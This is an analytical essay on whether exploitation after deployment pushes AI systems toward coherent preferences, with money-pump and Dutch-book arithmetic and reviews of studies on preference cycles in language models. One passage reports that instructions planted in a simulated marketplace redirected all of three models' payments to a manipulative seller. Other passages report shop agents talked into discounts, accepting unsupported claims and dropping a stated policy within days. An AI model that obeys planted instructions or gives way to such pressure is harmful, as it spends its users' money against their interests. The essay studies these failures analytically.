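# Whether exploitation after deployment trains AI systems out of inconsistent preferences

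## Exploitable preferences and the argument that deployment will correct them

Preference inconsistency is a pattern of choices or stated probabilities that no single ranking or set of probabilities could produce. A person or AI system that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea has inconsistent preferences. Economists and philosophers have studied such patterns for decades, largely because others can profit from them. Exploitation here means using a system's inconsistency to lead it, through choices it accepts, to an outcome that is worse by its own standard.

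AI systems now buy, book and negotiate for their users, so inconsistent preferences can cost someone money. One argument is that this problem will shrink with use, because people and other software with an incentive to find a system's weak points will exploit them, and the system or its developer will learn from the losses. Whether this happens depends on how developers train AI systems, what they record after deployment, and how well a lesson from one bad trade carries over to the next.

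### A money pump, step by step

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with but less money. Suppose an agent starts with A and 100 units of money. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit for any swap to something it prefers.

| The trader offers | The agent accepts because | It now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
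| C in return for A and 1 unit | it prefers C to A | C | 99 |
| B in return for C and 1 unit | it prefers B to C | B | 98 |
| A in return for B and 1 unit | it prefers A to B | A | 97 |

The agent has A again and is 3 units poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can start over. After ten rounds the agent has 70 units, and after 33 it has 1, enough for one more swap.

No ranking of the goods could produce this behavior. Suppose the agent gave each good a fixed score in money, written u(A), u(B) and u(C). Paying 1 unit to go from A to C makes sense only if u(C) − u(A) is at least 1. The other two swaps likewise need u(B) − u(C) and u(A) − u(B) to be at least 1, so the three differences would have to add up to at least 3. But they add up to 0, because each score is added once and subtracted once. An agent with fixed scores must therefore refuse at least one of the swaps, which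 breaks the loop.

Inconsistent preferences can cause waste even without a trader to exploit them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, spending time and energy without getting anywhere better. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives an example closer to the work of a software assistant. Her "Assistant-Bot" makes a series of choices for its user, each of which looks like an improvement on the one before. It agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, then to a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then to a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a plan with morning classes they cannot attend, when $5 would have bought ordinary membership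 without the restriction.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, at prices an agent has stated, that loses the agent money whatever happens. It exploits inconsistent probabilities in the way a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. For example, an agent that puts heads at 60% and tails at 70% will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the coin lands heads, and 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if it lands tails. Only one ticket can win, so the agent pays 1.30, gets back at most 1, and loses at least 0.30.

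### What training reaches

A modern AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. To train the model, a developer runs it on a set of cases and computes a number, the training loss, that measures how bad each response was. (Training loss is different from the money an agent loses in a trade.) The developer's software then calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the training loss fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. In reinforcement learning, the score measures success instead and is called the reward, and training increases it.

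Deployment is the period in which a released model serves users, customers or other software agents. The model's weights normally stay fixed during this period. Experience from deployment can change them only if the developer retrains the model on new cases or has set up a way to update the weights during use.

The arithmetic of the gradient explains why an inconsistency can survive all this. Write θ for the weights and ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on for the training loss on each of N cases. The total that training reduces is the average

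L(θ) = (ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)) / N,

and the gradient of L is the average of the gradients of the individual cases. Now let x be a money pump that appears nowhere among the N cases. The sum has no term for x, so the gradient has none either. The model could hand over its last unit to the pump and L would be exactly the same number.

Training on other cases may still remove the weakness by accident. A small training step of size η changes the loss on the pump by roughly

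−η × (gradient of ℓₓ · gradient of L),

where the dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the two directions largely agree, the product is positive, and training on ordinary cases reduces the loss on the pump too. If they are unrelated the pump stays as it was, and if they conflict it gets worse. A model that has learned steady prices from thousands of ordinary purchases may never form the A–B–C loop, though nobody ever showed it one.

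The training data can also contain all three choices without containing the loop. Suppose the developer scores each choice separately, and the people who supplied the right answers happened to favor A over B, B over C and C over A. A model that reproduces the cycle perfectly then has a training loss of zero. The fault shows up only when someone puts the choices in sequence and adds up the money lost.

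### The argument in five premises

Exploitation strings the choices together. If it first happens after release, it generates cases that training lacked, and those cases could in principle go back into training with a penalty attached. The argument that deployment will correct inconsistent preferences builds on this possibility. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. Deployed systems have exploitable inconsistencies.
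2. Someone exploits them.
3. Someone records the loss and recognizes it for what it is.
4. The record enters training as a penalty.
5. The correction spreads beyond the exploited cases.

If all five claims hold, use after deployment moves AI systems toward coherence, which means having consistent preferences across all the choices they may face, including those they never met in training. Without the claim that corrections spread, the argument supports only the conclusion that particular inconsistencies get corrected.

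Each premise is an empirical claim that can hold in part. For instance, researchers have measured inconsistent choices in current language models, but an inconsistency is exploitable only if somebody can use it to construct trades the model would accept. Feedback routes, the paths by which experience from deployment changes the model or the product around it, also differ greatly in speed and in what information they carry.

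The argument's premises are also in tension. An exploiter who wants to keep earning has a reason to take small amounts and make each trade look normal, so profitable exploitation tends to go unrecognized. The inconsistencies still present at release have already survived the developer's training and testing, and some will be obscure enough that users seldom run into them either.

### The case for a pressure toward coherence

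Omohundro argued at a University of Memphis conference in March 2008 that adversaries correct inconsistent preferences. He started from the expected utility theorem of economics. In his reading, an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it gave every outcome a value, weighted the values by their probabilities and chose the action with the highest average. Adversaries have an incentive to look for agents they can exploit and take their money. Other agents in a market therefore push each participant toward more rational behavior, and competing species do something similar to one another in evolution.

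Omohundro also said that markets and evolution can press only on behavior that competitors are currently exploiting. His argument for full coherence relied instead on a self-improving AI that examines its own structure and removes every vulnerability it can foresee, as long as removal does not take too many resources. This process requires neither exploitation nor deployment. His account therefore predicts that learning from use will repair the inconsistencies that are being exploited, but gives no reason to expect it to repair others.

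Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, broadened the argument by connecting inconsistency to ordinary waste. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A $1 million liver transplant would save one child, while a $100,000 dialysis machine would save three people. If ten of these machines are available and Robert buys the transplant instead, he saves one person with money that could have saved thirty. In general, unless Robert's choices fit some single price per life (leaving aside options too large for his remaining budget), he could save more people by spending the same money differently.

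This helps the argument about deployment more than the money pump does. Suppose a developer records only how much an assistant gets done with a given budget. An assistant that pays inconsistent prices will do worse on that measure, and training on the measure will penalize it, even if the developer doesn't know about money pumps and no adversary has exploited the assistant. The argument then depends less on the premise that someone exploits the weakness, because everyday work exposes it. However, the measure is noisy, because budget results combine losses from inconsistent prices with the effects of bad luck, poor information and mistakes, and training penalizes all of them together.

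Yudkowsky's essay grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an earlier page on Arbital, the website he wrote the essay for, claims that optimization should remove any incoherence simple enough for a human to predict if it is strong and general enough to reliably eliminate behavior that some easily computed alternative beats outright. Generality is the more important condition here, because retraining on a file of recorded losses may be strong, in that it drives those losses to zero, without being general at all.

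Grace offers the most careful version. She treats coherence arguments as describing an incentive, a "force" that acts on agents in three ways. First, agents may have reason to reform their own preferences. Second, the people who produce agents may have reason to make them more coherent, or the selection processes that produce them may favor coherence. Third, coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Correction through deployment falls mainly under the second and partly under the third. Customers drop the assistant that wastes their money, and the developer that loses them retrains or replaces it.

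An incentive to correct inconsistent preferences may not change them. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page Grace wrote for the AI Impacts research project, lists four other conditions that must hold before an entity reforms itself. The entity must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in a logical relation among preferences that it cannot easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for it to prioritize the problem. The prospect of loss must move it toward coherence, when it might instead conclude that losing the money was fine because every exchange along the way was good. And it must be able to change its own preferences.

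A released model with fixed weights cannot alter its own preferences, so the developer has to meet these conditions in its place. An outside party already has a motive to bring the agent's preferences into line with its own, and AI Impacts doubts that coherence adds much to that motive. A developer will correct what annoys customers or costs the company money, and these corrections will make the model's preferences coherent to the extent that the developer's own demands are coherent.

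Grace does not claim to know how strong the force is, and her evidence suggests it can be weak. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Many people fall for the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which the common answers are inconsistent with any fixed values for the prizes. Retraining a model takes far less time than evolution, so the comparison does not settle the question for AI. But it is evidence against assuming that agents who lose by their inconsistencies will soon become consistent.

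### Whether a log of trades can show an inconsistency

Grace wrote her essay in reply to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who points out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, shares his objection. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground may have a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Similarly, an airline hasn't money-pumped a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home, because the tourist wanted the trip.

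The argument that deployment will correct exploitable preferences requires someone to recognize the loss, and the objection casts doubt on that step. A log with three paid swaps and a return to A is consistent with an exploited agent, but equally consistent with an agent that wanted a turn with each good and thought 3 units a fair price. Similarly, in the gym example, Assistant-Bot might, as Grace remarks, prefer talking to the sales bot over ending the conversation.

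Timing is a further difficulty, because the textbook theorems deal with hypothetical choices made at a single instant, whereas a log records choices made one after another. Whether the log shows incoherence depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a state, such as holding A with 97 units, the agent in the table above is plainly incoherent. If an outcome is an entire history, the agent may prefer the history with three swaps, and then no behavior could show that it is incoherent.

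Grace has two answers to Shah. The first is that coherence can matter without ruling out any behavior, as long as it makes some behavior more likely. The second is that preferences are more than a summary of behavior. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they resolve their conflict. An agent whose internal preferences conflict is under similar pressure to change, whether or not an observer could interpret its past behavior as consistent.

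This is persuasive for an agent that can examine its own preferences, but it is less help to a developer reading logs, who sees only what the agent did. For deployed assistants, the better reply is that they work for somebody. The user has usually said what the assistant is for, and nobody who asks for a cheap gym membership secretly wants to pay more for less. In a footnote, Grace describes a user who would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent if it especially values red balls on Tuesdays, but user and AI together have done worse than they could. She expects such mismatches to produce a pressure much like the pressure for coherence. Training that scores final results works the same way. If reward depends on the money left at the end, a policy of trading in circles earns less reward, even if some complicated preference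 over histories would make it coherent. This has an effect only if the policy trades in circles during training.

### Whether the correction is worth its cost

Even a known inconsistency may not be worth removing. An agent loses nothing in trades from an inconsistency that nobody exploits. To exploit it, somebody must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means. An agent with cyclic preferences over a rare mineral is in no danger from traders who have none of the mineral. Even a perfectly coherent agent can lose to fraudsters who give it false information, investors who know more than it does, and stronger parties who threaten it. A developer with a limited budget for improving its system may do better to spend it on detecting lies than on removing inconsistencies.

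Consistency also takes computation. With a detailed enough description of the world, exact maximization of expected utility is intractable, and coarser descriptions make it feasible by leaving out detail that the system may need. Making a successor consistent can also be undesirable by the inconsistent agent's own preferences. Suppose an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is building its successor. To make the successor consistent, it must drop one of the three preferences. If it drops the third and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to trade C for A. The original agent prefers C, so it regards that as paying to make things worse.

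Companies provide some evidence that leaving inconsistency alone can be better on balance. A board of three that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even though every member has a consistent ranking. This happens if one member ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Many companies in harsh markets have boards that decide by majority vote, and they survive. Either rivals seldom manage to exploit the cycles, or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

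Defenders of the argument can fall back on the weaker claim that competitive pressure may still make AI systems more consistent than they would otherwise be, mostly in situations they meet often, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems right, and it fits Omohundro's remark about markets. But it supports expecting good behavior only where bad behavior has led to losses, not coherence across all the choices a system may face.

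### Patch, avoidance rule or coherence

Suppose the losses do get back into training and the A–B–C agent stops paying. Several quite different changes would have that result.

The retraining may have produced a patch, a correction that removes the exploited cases and close copies of them but leaves the wider inconsistency. In that case, the agent refuses to pay for a swap from A to C but still pays to trade in the same kind of circle with D, E and F. Or the retraining may have produced an avoidance rule, a learned habit of declining a kind of deal or task, which stops the losses without making preferences consistent. An agent that turns down every swap with a fee is safe from money pumps, but it will also never pay 1 unit for something worth 10. To become coherent, the agent would have to give up one of its three preferences, say by coming to prefer A to C, and have no such loops among all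 other goods.

| Change in the agent | The recorded loop through A, C and B | A new loop through D, E and F | One swap that costs 1 unit and gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Stops paying | Pays 3 units per round | Accepts |
| Avoidance rule against fees | Stops paying | Refuses | Refuses |
| Coherence | Stops paying | Refuses at least one swap | Accepts |

All three agents have the same entry in the column for the recorded loop. A training loss computed from recorded exploitation is therefore equally low for all three and does not favor the coherent one. Which agent training produces depends on which change to the weights is easiest to make and on what other cases are in the training data. To find out which agent it has, a developer must test it on the offers in the other two columns.

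An agent can also avoid loss through the way it chooses, without changing its preferences. For example, an agent might prefer A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but have no preference between A and B or between B and A−. Economists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. A gap differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−. An agent with these gaps may swap A for B and then B for A−, since it objects to neither trade, and end up with something it ranks below what it had at the start.

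An agent can avoid this with a simple policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it refuses to trade B for A−. The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference if it knows which offers are coming, plans ahead, and has transitive strict preferences (so that preferring X to Y and Y to Z always means preferring X to Z). The agent cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility, because that would require assigning a value to every option and therefore comparing every pair, but money pumps of this sort cannot exploit it. The old claim that an agent must either maximize expected utility or be open to exploitation is therefore too strong, and exploitation in deployment does little to push a system to fill gaps in its preferences.

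The policy works differently on cyclic preferences. Suppose the A–B–C agent adopts it. The agent pays 1 unit to swap A for C, then refuses B because it ranks B below the A it gave up. The pump stops after one payment, and by its own standard the agent has not lost, since it preferred C to keeping both A and the unit. But it has refused to swap C for B even though it prefers B, so the policy stops the cycle only by overriding one of the preferences that form it. The arithmetic of the money pump leads to the same conclusion. If no loop of swaps can extract money from an agent, then an agent that pays to go from X to Y and from Y to Z must demand money to go from Z back to X.

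The policy also requires a record of the options the assistant has turned down. If the assistant starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, a trader can get around the policy by spreading the swaps over several conversations.

### How the premises multiply

When premises hold only in part, their shortfalls multiply. The figures that follow are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. Say that a model takes part in 100 million interactions and that people exploit its inconsistencies in 1,000 of them. The developer recognizes 5% of these as exploitation, which makes 50. Of the 50, it can use 20% for training; the rest lack a record of the earlier trades, perhaps, or come from customers who have not agreed to such use. That leaves

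1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10

training examples, or one for every 10 million interactions. If the developer adds them to a retraining set of 100,000 cases (another invented figure), they supply 0.01% of the terms in the average that training reduces.

Better detection would help in proportion. Recognizing 50% of the exploitations would give 100 examples, as would ten times as much exploitation at the old rate of recognition. But the factors are unlikely to be independent. If one trader repeats a single trick a thousand times, the developer will probably notice, but the ten examples will then all show the same trick, which makes them good for patching it. If a thousand traders each find a different trick and take a small sum, the examples would be varied enough to teach the system something more general, but few people would notice any of them.

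Ten examples can still be enough to correct the system if a developer understands them. An engineer can take one recorded money pump, write thousands of variants with other goods, other prices and longer loops, and train the system on those. The size of the correction then depends much more on whether someone at the company recognized the kind of mistake than on how often the system was exploited.

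## Which weaknesses of deployed models are exploitable inconsistencies

Exploitation after deployment can correct inconsistent preferences only if deployed systems have exploitable inconsistencies and someone exploits them. AI agents lose money to the people they deal with. In 2025, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into discounts, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. But such losses need not come from inconsistent preferences, since an agent with consistent preferences can also lose money through ignorance or deception. Training on these losses may make the agent better informed or more suspicious without making its preferences more consistent.

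### Telling inconsistency apart from other weaknesses

Ignorance caused the shop's steepest loss. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the experiment, reports that employees began ordering cubes of tungsten and other metals. The shopkeeper, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold them for less than it had paid. A tester can check for ignorance by supplying the missing fact and repeating the offer. If the agent then asks for a higher price, it lacked information.

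Gullibility means accepting a claim or an appeal without good grounds. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a vote to name an AI "CEO" that would supervise Claudius. One employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this, and after further prompting it announced that a human employee, Mihir, was the new CEO. The test for gullibility is to make the same request without the unsupported claim.

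An outsider can also plant a command in text that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market in which AI assistants shop for consumers and other agents sell for businesses. InfoQ (2025) reported that planted instructions redirected all the payments of three models (GPT-4o, GPTOSS-20b and Qwen3-4b) to the manipulative seller. If deleting the instruction restores normal payments, the loss came from the assistant following that instruction, not from how it ranked the sellers.

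Random variation is easy to mistake for a cycle. Language models usually draw each answer at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model has no preference among A, B and C and chooses between each pair as if by tossing a fair coin. The three tosses have eight equally likely results, and two of them form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). A single round of questions would therefore show a cycle a quarter of the time. Asking each question many times reveals the randomness, because the answers split about evenly. A trader might still profit from such a model by repeating an offer until it accepts, but could not count on it accepting any particular offer.

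| Suspected cause | What to change | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Supply the missing fact | The agent stops making the losing trade |
| Gullibility | Drop the unsupported claim, keep the offer | The agent refuses |
| Planted instructions | Delete them from the text the agent reads | The agent deals normally |
| Random variation | Ask each question many times | The cycle disappears from the usual answers |
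| Preference inconsistency | Do all of the above, then add up the trades at the agent's own prices | A certain loss remains |

Someone can exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences, and cause it a loss, by choosing which offers to make at prices the agent itself accepts. This doesn't require lies, hidden commands or better information than the agent has.

### Guaranteed profits from stated probabilities

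Stated probabilities give the cleanest measurements, because a Dutch book proves a loss without anyone having to know the model's preferences. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, to forecast stock returns. Each question showed 60 days of a stock's past returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range or set of ranges. They divided returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, which gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples. They asked every question in a separate session, as if each came from a different user, and repeated the process for 100 combinations of stock and date.

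They then treated the model's probabilities as prices and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i and bᵢ for the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

In words, the bettor chooses stakes that add up to at most 1 and counts only the worst outcome.

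In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two ranges together make up the third, so the first two probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each narrow range and sell a third of a unit on the wide one. This brings in

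(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 = 0.0334 / 3 ≈ 0.0111

before the market opens, and after that the bets cancel. If the return lands in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third of a unit on that bet and owes a third on the wide one. If it lands outside both, nobody owes anything. The three stakes add up to 1, so the guaranteed profit is 0.0111 per unit staked.

The same number measures how far the answers are from being consistent. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 would make them consistent, and no set of smaller changes would.

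Average profit per unit staked ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In a typical set of answers from the Mistral model, at least one probability would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared forecasting errors between 0.197 and 0.216. A forecaster can be coherent but wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

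Random variation explains little of the result for GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar asked it each question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical every time. But they asked the other 14 models each question only once, so those scores, including the 0.199, may reflect both stable incoherence and noise.

GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished when it got all 14 questions in a single query. Irrelevant remarks in the question raised incoherence, in the worst cases about tenfold. A non-expert's gut feeling that the probability was "around 70%" and a statement of optimism raised it most, but a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70% also raised it. A bettor could therefore add such remarks to make a model less consistent before betting against it, and would do better to ask related questions in separate conversations.

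These profits measure incoherence. Nobody could have collected them, because the models were not offering to trade at the prices they stated. The study only partly supports the first premise. The inconsistencies are real and stable, and someone could turn them into guaranteed losses for a model if it had to honor its forecasts as bets.

### Cycles and what might produce them

Choices between goods are harder to test, because researchers have to separate a stable cycle from ordinary variation in a model's answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models every possible pair from lists of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers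 presented each pair in both orders and four wordings, and repeated every version.

GPT-OSS 20B's preferences formed a clear cycle on the question about the car. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Researchers usually explain such cycles as noise around a single ranking. On this view each item has a fixed score, chance adds something to or subtracts something from each score, and the model picks whichever item comes out higher. Any model that works this way obeys a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, then it picks A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices:

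p(A over C) ≥ max( p(A over B), p(B over C) ).

Chawla and colleagues measured how far the real choices broke this rule and compared that with 1,000 simulated data sets whose choices came from a single noisy ranking. The real violations were larger in nearly all combinations of model and task. They remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

This rules out one noisy ranking as the full explanation, but a model can violate the rule without being vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. The model breaks the rule, which requires at least 90% for the last pair. But its usual choices still rank A first, B second and C third, so they contain no loop that a trader offering swaps could exploit. The test counts such cases together with true cycles.

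Their own explanation is that the models draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. In each comparison the model in effect picks one of them and answers by it:

p(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ].

Here πₖ is the chance of using ranking k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ranking, and αₖ is the chance of guessing. The function σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. In most cases this formula predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, and it did best on the isotopes and the car dilemmas.

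Consistent rankings can combine into a cycle. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagines a model that puts a weight of 0.4 on the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 on each of B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. A beats B in the first and third rankings, B beats C in the first two, and C beats A in the last three, with a combined weight of 0.6 in each case. A model that always gives its most probable answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time, much as a company board can when it decides by majority vote. Repeating the questions won't remove this cycle.

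Goldstein concludes that language models are bound to be open to money pumps when the questions come in separate conversations, but this depends on the weight being spread over enough rankings. If one ranking has more than half the weight, the most probable answers all follow it and no cycle appears. This may be true of some models on some subjects. For Gemma 4 31B, the fitted formula needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks. But the model's violations of the rule were still larger than noise would produce, so several rankings can't be the whole explanation.

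Part of the inconsistency is confusion about facts. Denver is the third-largest city on the list in two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, which have a combined weight of 41%, but it is 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Giving the model a census table would presumably fix this.

### Studies that find consistent choices

Other work finds models close to consistent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, they checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. Eleven models did so in at least 95.7% of cases, and four of them did so every time. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 85.7%.

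Portfolios that differ in only two numbers are much easier to rank than jokes or lives, which may account for some of the difference. The method also matters, because many of the models favored an option for its label or its place in the list. When options A and B were the same portfolio, several models put nearly all their probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results before checking for cycles. That is the right way to find out what a model prefers, but a trader chooses the order of the options and has no reason to average.

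The two economists point out that the bias costs nothing when the options are identical, and they expect it to show only when the model is close to indifferent. A trader could deliberately keep the model close to indifference. Suppose, for illustration, that the favored position makes up for 0.2 percentage points of return. An agent holding a portfolio that returns 10% would then swap it for one that returns 9.9% if the ​new one were in the favored position, and then swap that for one that returns 9.8%. After ten such swaps it would hold a portfolio that returns 9%, which it would have refused at the start. No single ranking of portfolios is consistent with all of these choices, and a test on averaged answers would miss the inconsistency.

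Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and the models' choices also passed checks for transitivity. Such high accuracy shows that one ranking summarizes a model's choices well, but not that the remaining 5.6% is harmless. An exploiter needs only one cycle, and a list of 50 outcomes contains 19,600 triples, so even if 99% of them were free of cycles, 196 would not be.

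The studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhou and Ackerman's method would detect a model whose choices mostly failed to fit a ranking, while the test that Chawla and colleagues used detects small departures from a ranking if they have a pattern. A model can be predictable in 19 out of 20 choices and still have loops in the rest.

Zhou and Ackerman's main finding is a separate reason to doubt that such loops can cost anyone money. They told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text, such as an essay or translation, won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the model how important it was to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. If a preference stated in a survey has so little influence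 on a model's work, a cycle among survey answers may not reappear when the model is spending money.

### Losses by agents that trade

Evidence for the second premise has to come from losses that people have actually caused, and the best-described examples are from Anthropic's shops. Most of them fail the test for inconsistency. In the first phase, customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and others then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted them. An employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius accepted the point and announced that it would stop offering discounts, but was offering them again within days. Forgetting and eagerness to please explain this reversal without any cycle in its preferences. Anthropic reported that learning and memory were substantial problems for the agent, and suspected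 that its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shops mostly made money. Employees then tried more sophisticated tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. If a shop sells a bar for $90 that others will buy for $100, the customer can make $10 because the shop doesn't know the market price. This would be a money pump only if the shop also bought the bar back for more than $90. Another employee nearly got the agents to sign a contract fixing the January price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, until a colleague told them that US law forbids onion futures. Anyone with a better forecast of onion prices could have profited from that contract, but again because the agents knew less.

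The closest example of inconsistent preferences came from Seymour Cash, the AI model that Anthropic appointed as Claudius's chief executive to impose discipline. Under its supervision, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the number of refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and store credits give up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. An agent that refuses to lose $1 to please a customer but agrees to lose $10 values goodwill inconsistently, and a customer who noticed could ask for a refund instead of a discount. However, refunds may have gone to customers with better reasons to complain, so they aren't directly comparable to discounts.

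*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a research paper on experiments in Microsoft's simulated market, reports a purer case. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, which made fast replies 10 to 30 times as advantageous as quality. An assistant that buys from whichever seller answers first will choose X over Y one day and Y over X the next, and no ranking of the offers fits both choices. A seller can exploit this honestly by replying quickly, and the customer ends up with a worse purchase. Taking the first adequate offer can make sense when delay is harmful, but that hardly justifies favoring speed over quality by so much.

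| Case | Setting | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Real shop | Ignorance |
| Discounts given after appeals from customers | Real shop | Gullibility |
| Attempts to buy gold below market price | Real shop | Ignorance |
| Refunds granted where discounts were refused | Real shop | Possibly inconsistency |
| Payments redirected to a manipulative seller | Simulation | Planted instructions |
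| First proposal accepted regardless of quality | Simulation | Inconsistency, but no loop |

None of these is a money pump, because nobody led an agent through a cycle of trades. The cases are few, and the agents in them ran on models from 2025 or earlier. The customers in the real shops were mostly Anthropic employees who were there for fun. Microsoft built a simulation because it considered live markets too risky for studying manipulation and bias. Neither the shops nor the simulation shows how professional traders treat the agents that now buy and negotiate for customers.

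### What an exploiter needs

An inconsistency is worth exploiting only if the profit justifies the effort. At a guaranteed profit of $0.002 per dollar staked, a bettor would have to stake $50,000 to earn $100 from GPT-OSS-120B, and a 1% fee on the stakes would turn the profit into a loss. Earning the same amount from Mistral Small 3.2 would require a stake of about $500. Preference cycles over jokes and isotopes are worth nothing to an exploiter unless somebody can sell the items involved. People also have little reason to search for cycles when simpler methods work. When Anthropic handed its shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, they found ways to get goods for free.

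The exploiter must also know where the inconsistency is. Finding a cycle among 50 goods could take up to 1,225 comparisons, each repeated to rule out chance. This is easy if the target runs on an open-weight model, because the exploiter can question a private copy. Buchanan and Foster read the scores behind each answer directly from seven such models, so they didn't need to repeat the question. But a company's instructions and tools may change the agent's preferences, so a cycle in the private copy might not exist in the deployed agent.

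Exploitation depends on repeated access, and on whether that access comes within one conversation or across several. Within one conversation, a model can see its earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them. Goldstein argues that this removes the barrier to consistency in principle, and the 14 stock forecasts that became coherent in a single query support his claim. An exploiter therefore does best with separate conversations. But the agent must carry its goods and money from one conversation to the next, or its trades cannot form a loop. If 14 users each get one forecast from an inconsistent set, nobody holds the losing combination of bets.

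Finally, the agent must be able to commit resources. A chatbot that gives a bad forecast loses nothing, although a user who acts on it might. Claudius could set prices and issue discount codes, so customers could take money from it. But even in the second phase it had no access to a payment system and had to go through a human to buy anything. A trader trying to sell it the same goods repeatedly would have needed that person to go along with each purchase.

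## Whether a loss is recorded, recognized and available for training

An agent that controls money can lose it through inconsistent preferences. The loss can lead to a correction only if somebody records it, recognizes the mistake behind it and has permission to train a model on the record. A loss that would be obvious to anyone who saw the whole series of trades can go unnoticed, because the developer, the customer and the sellers each see only part of the series.

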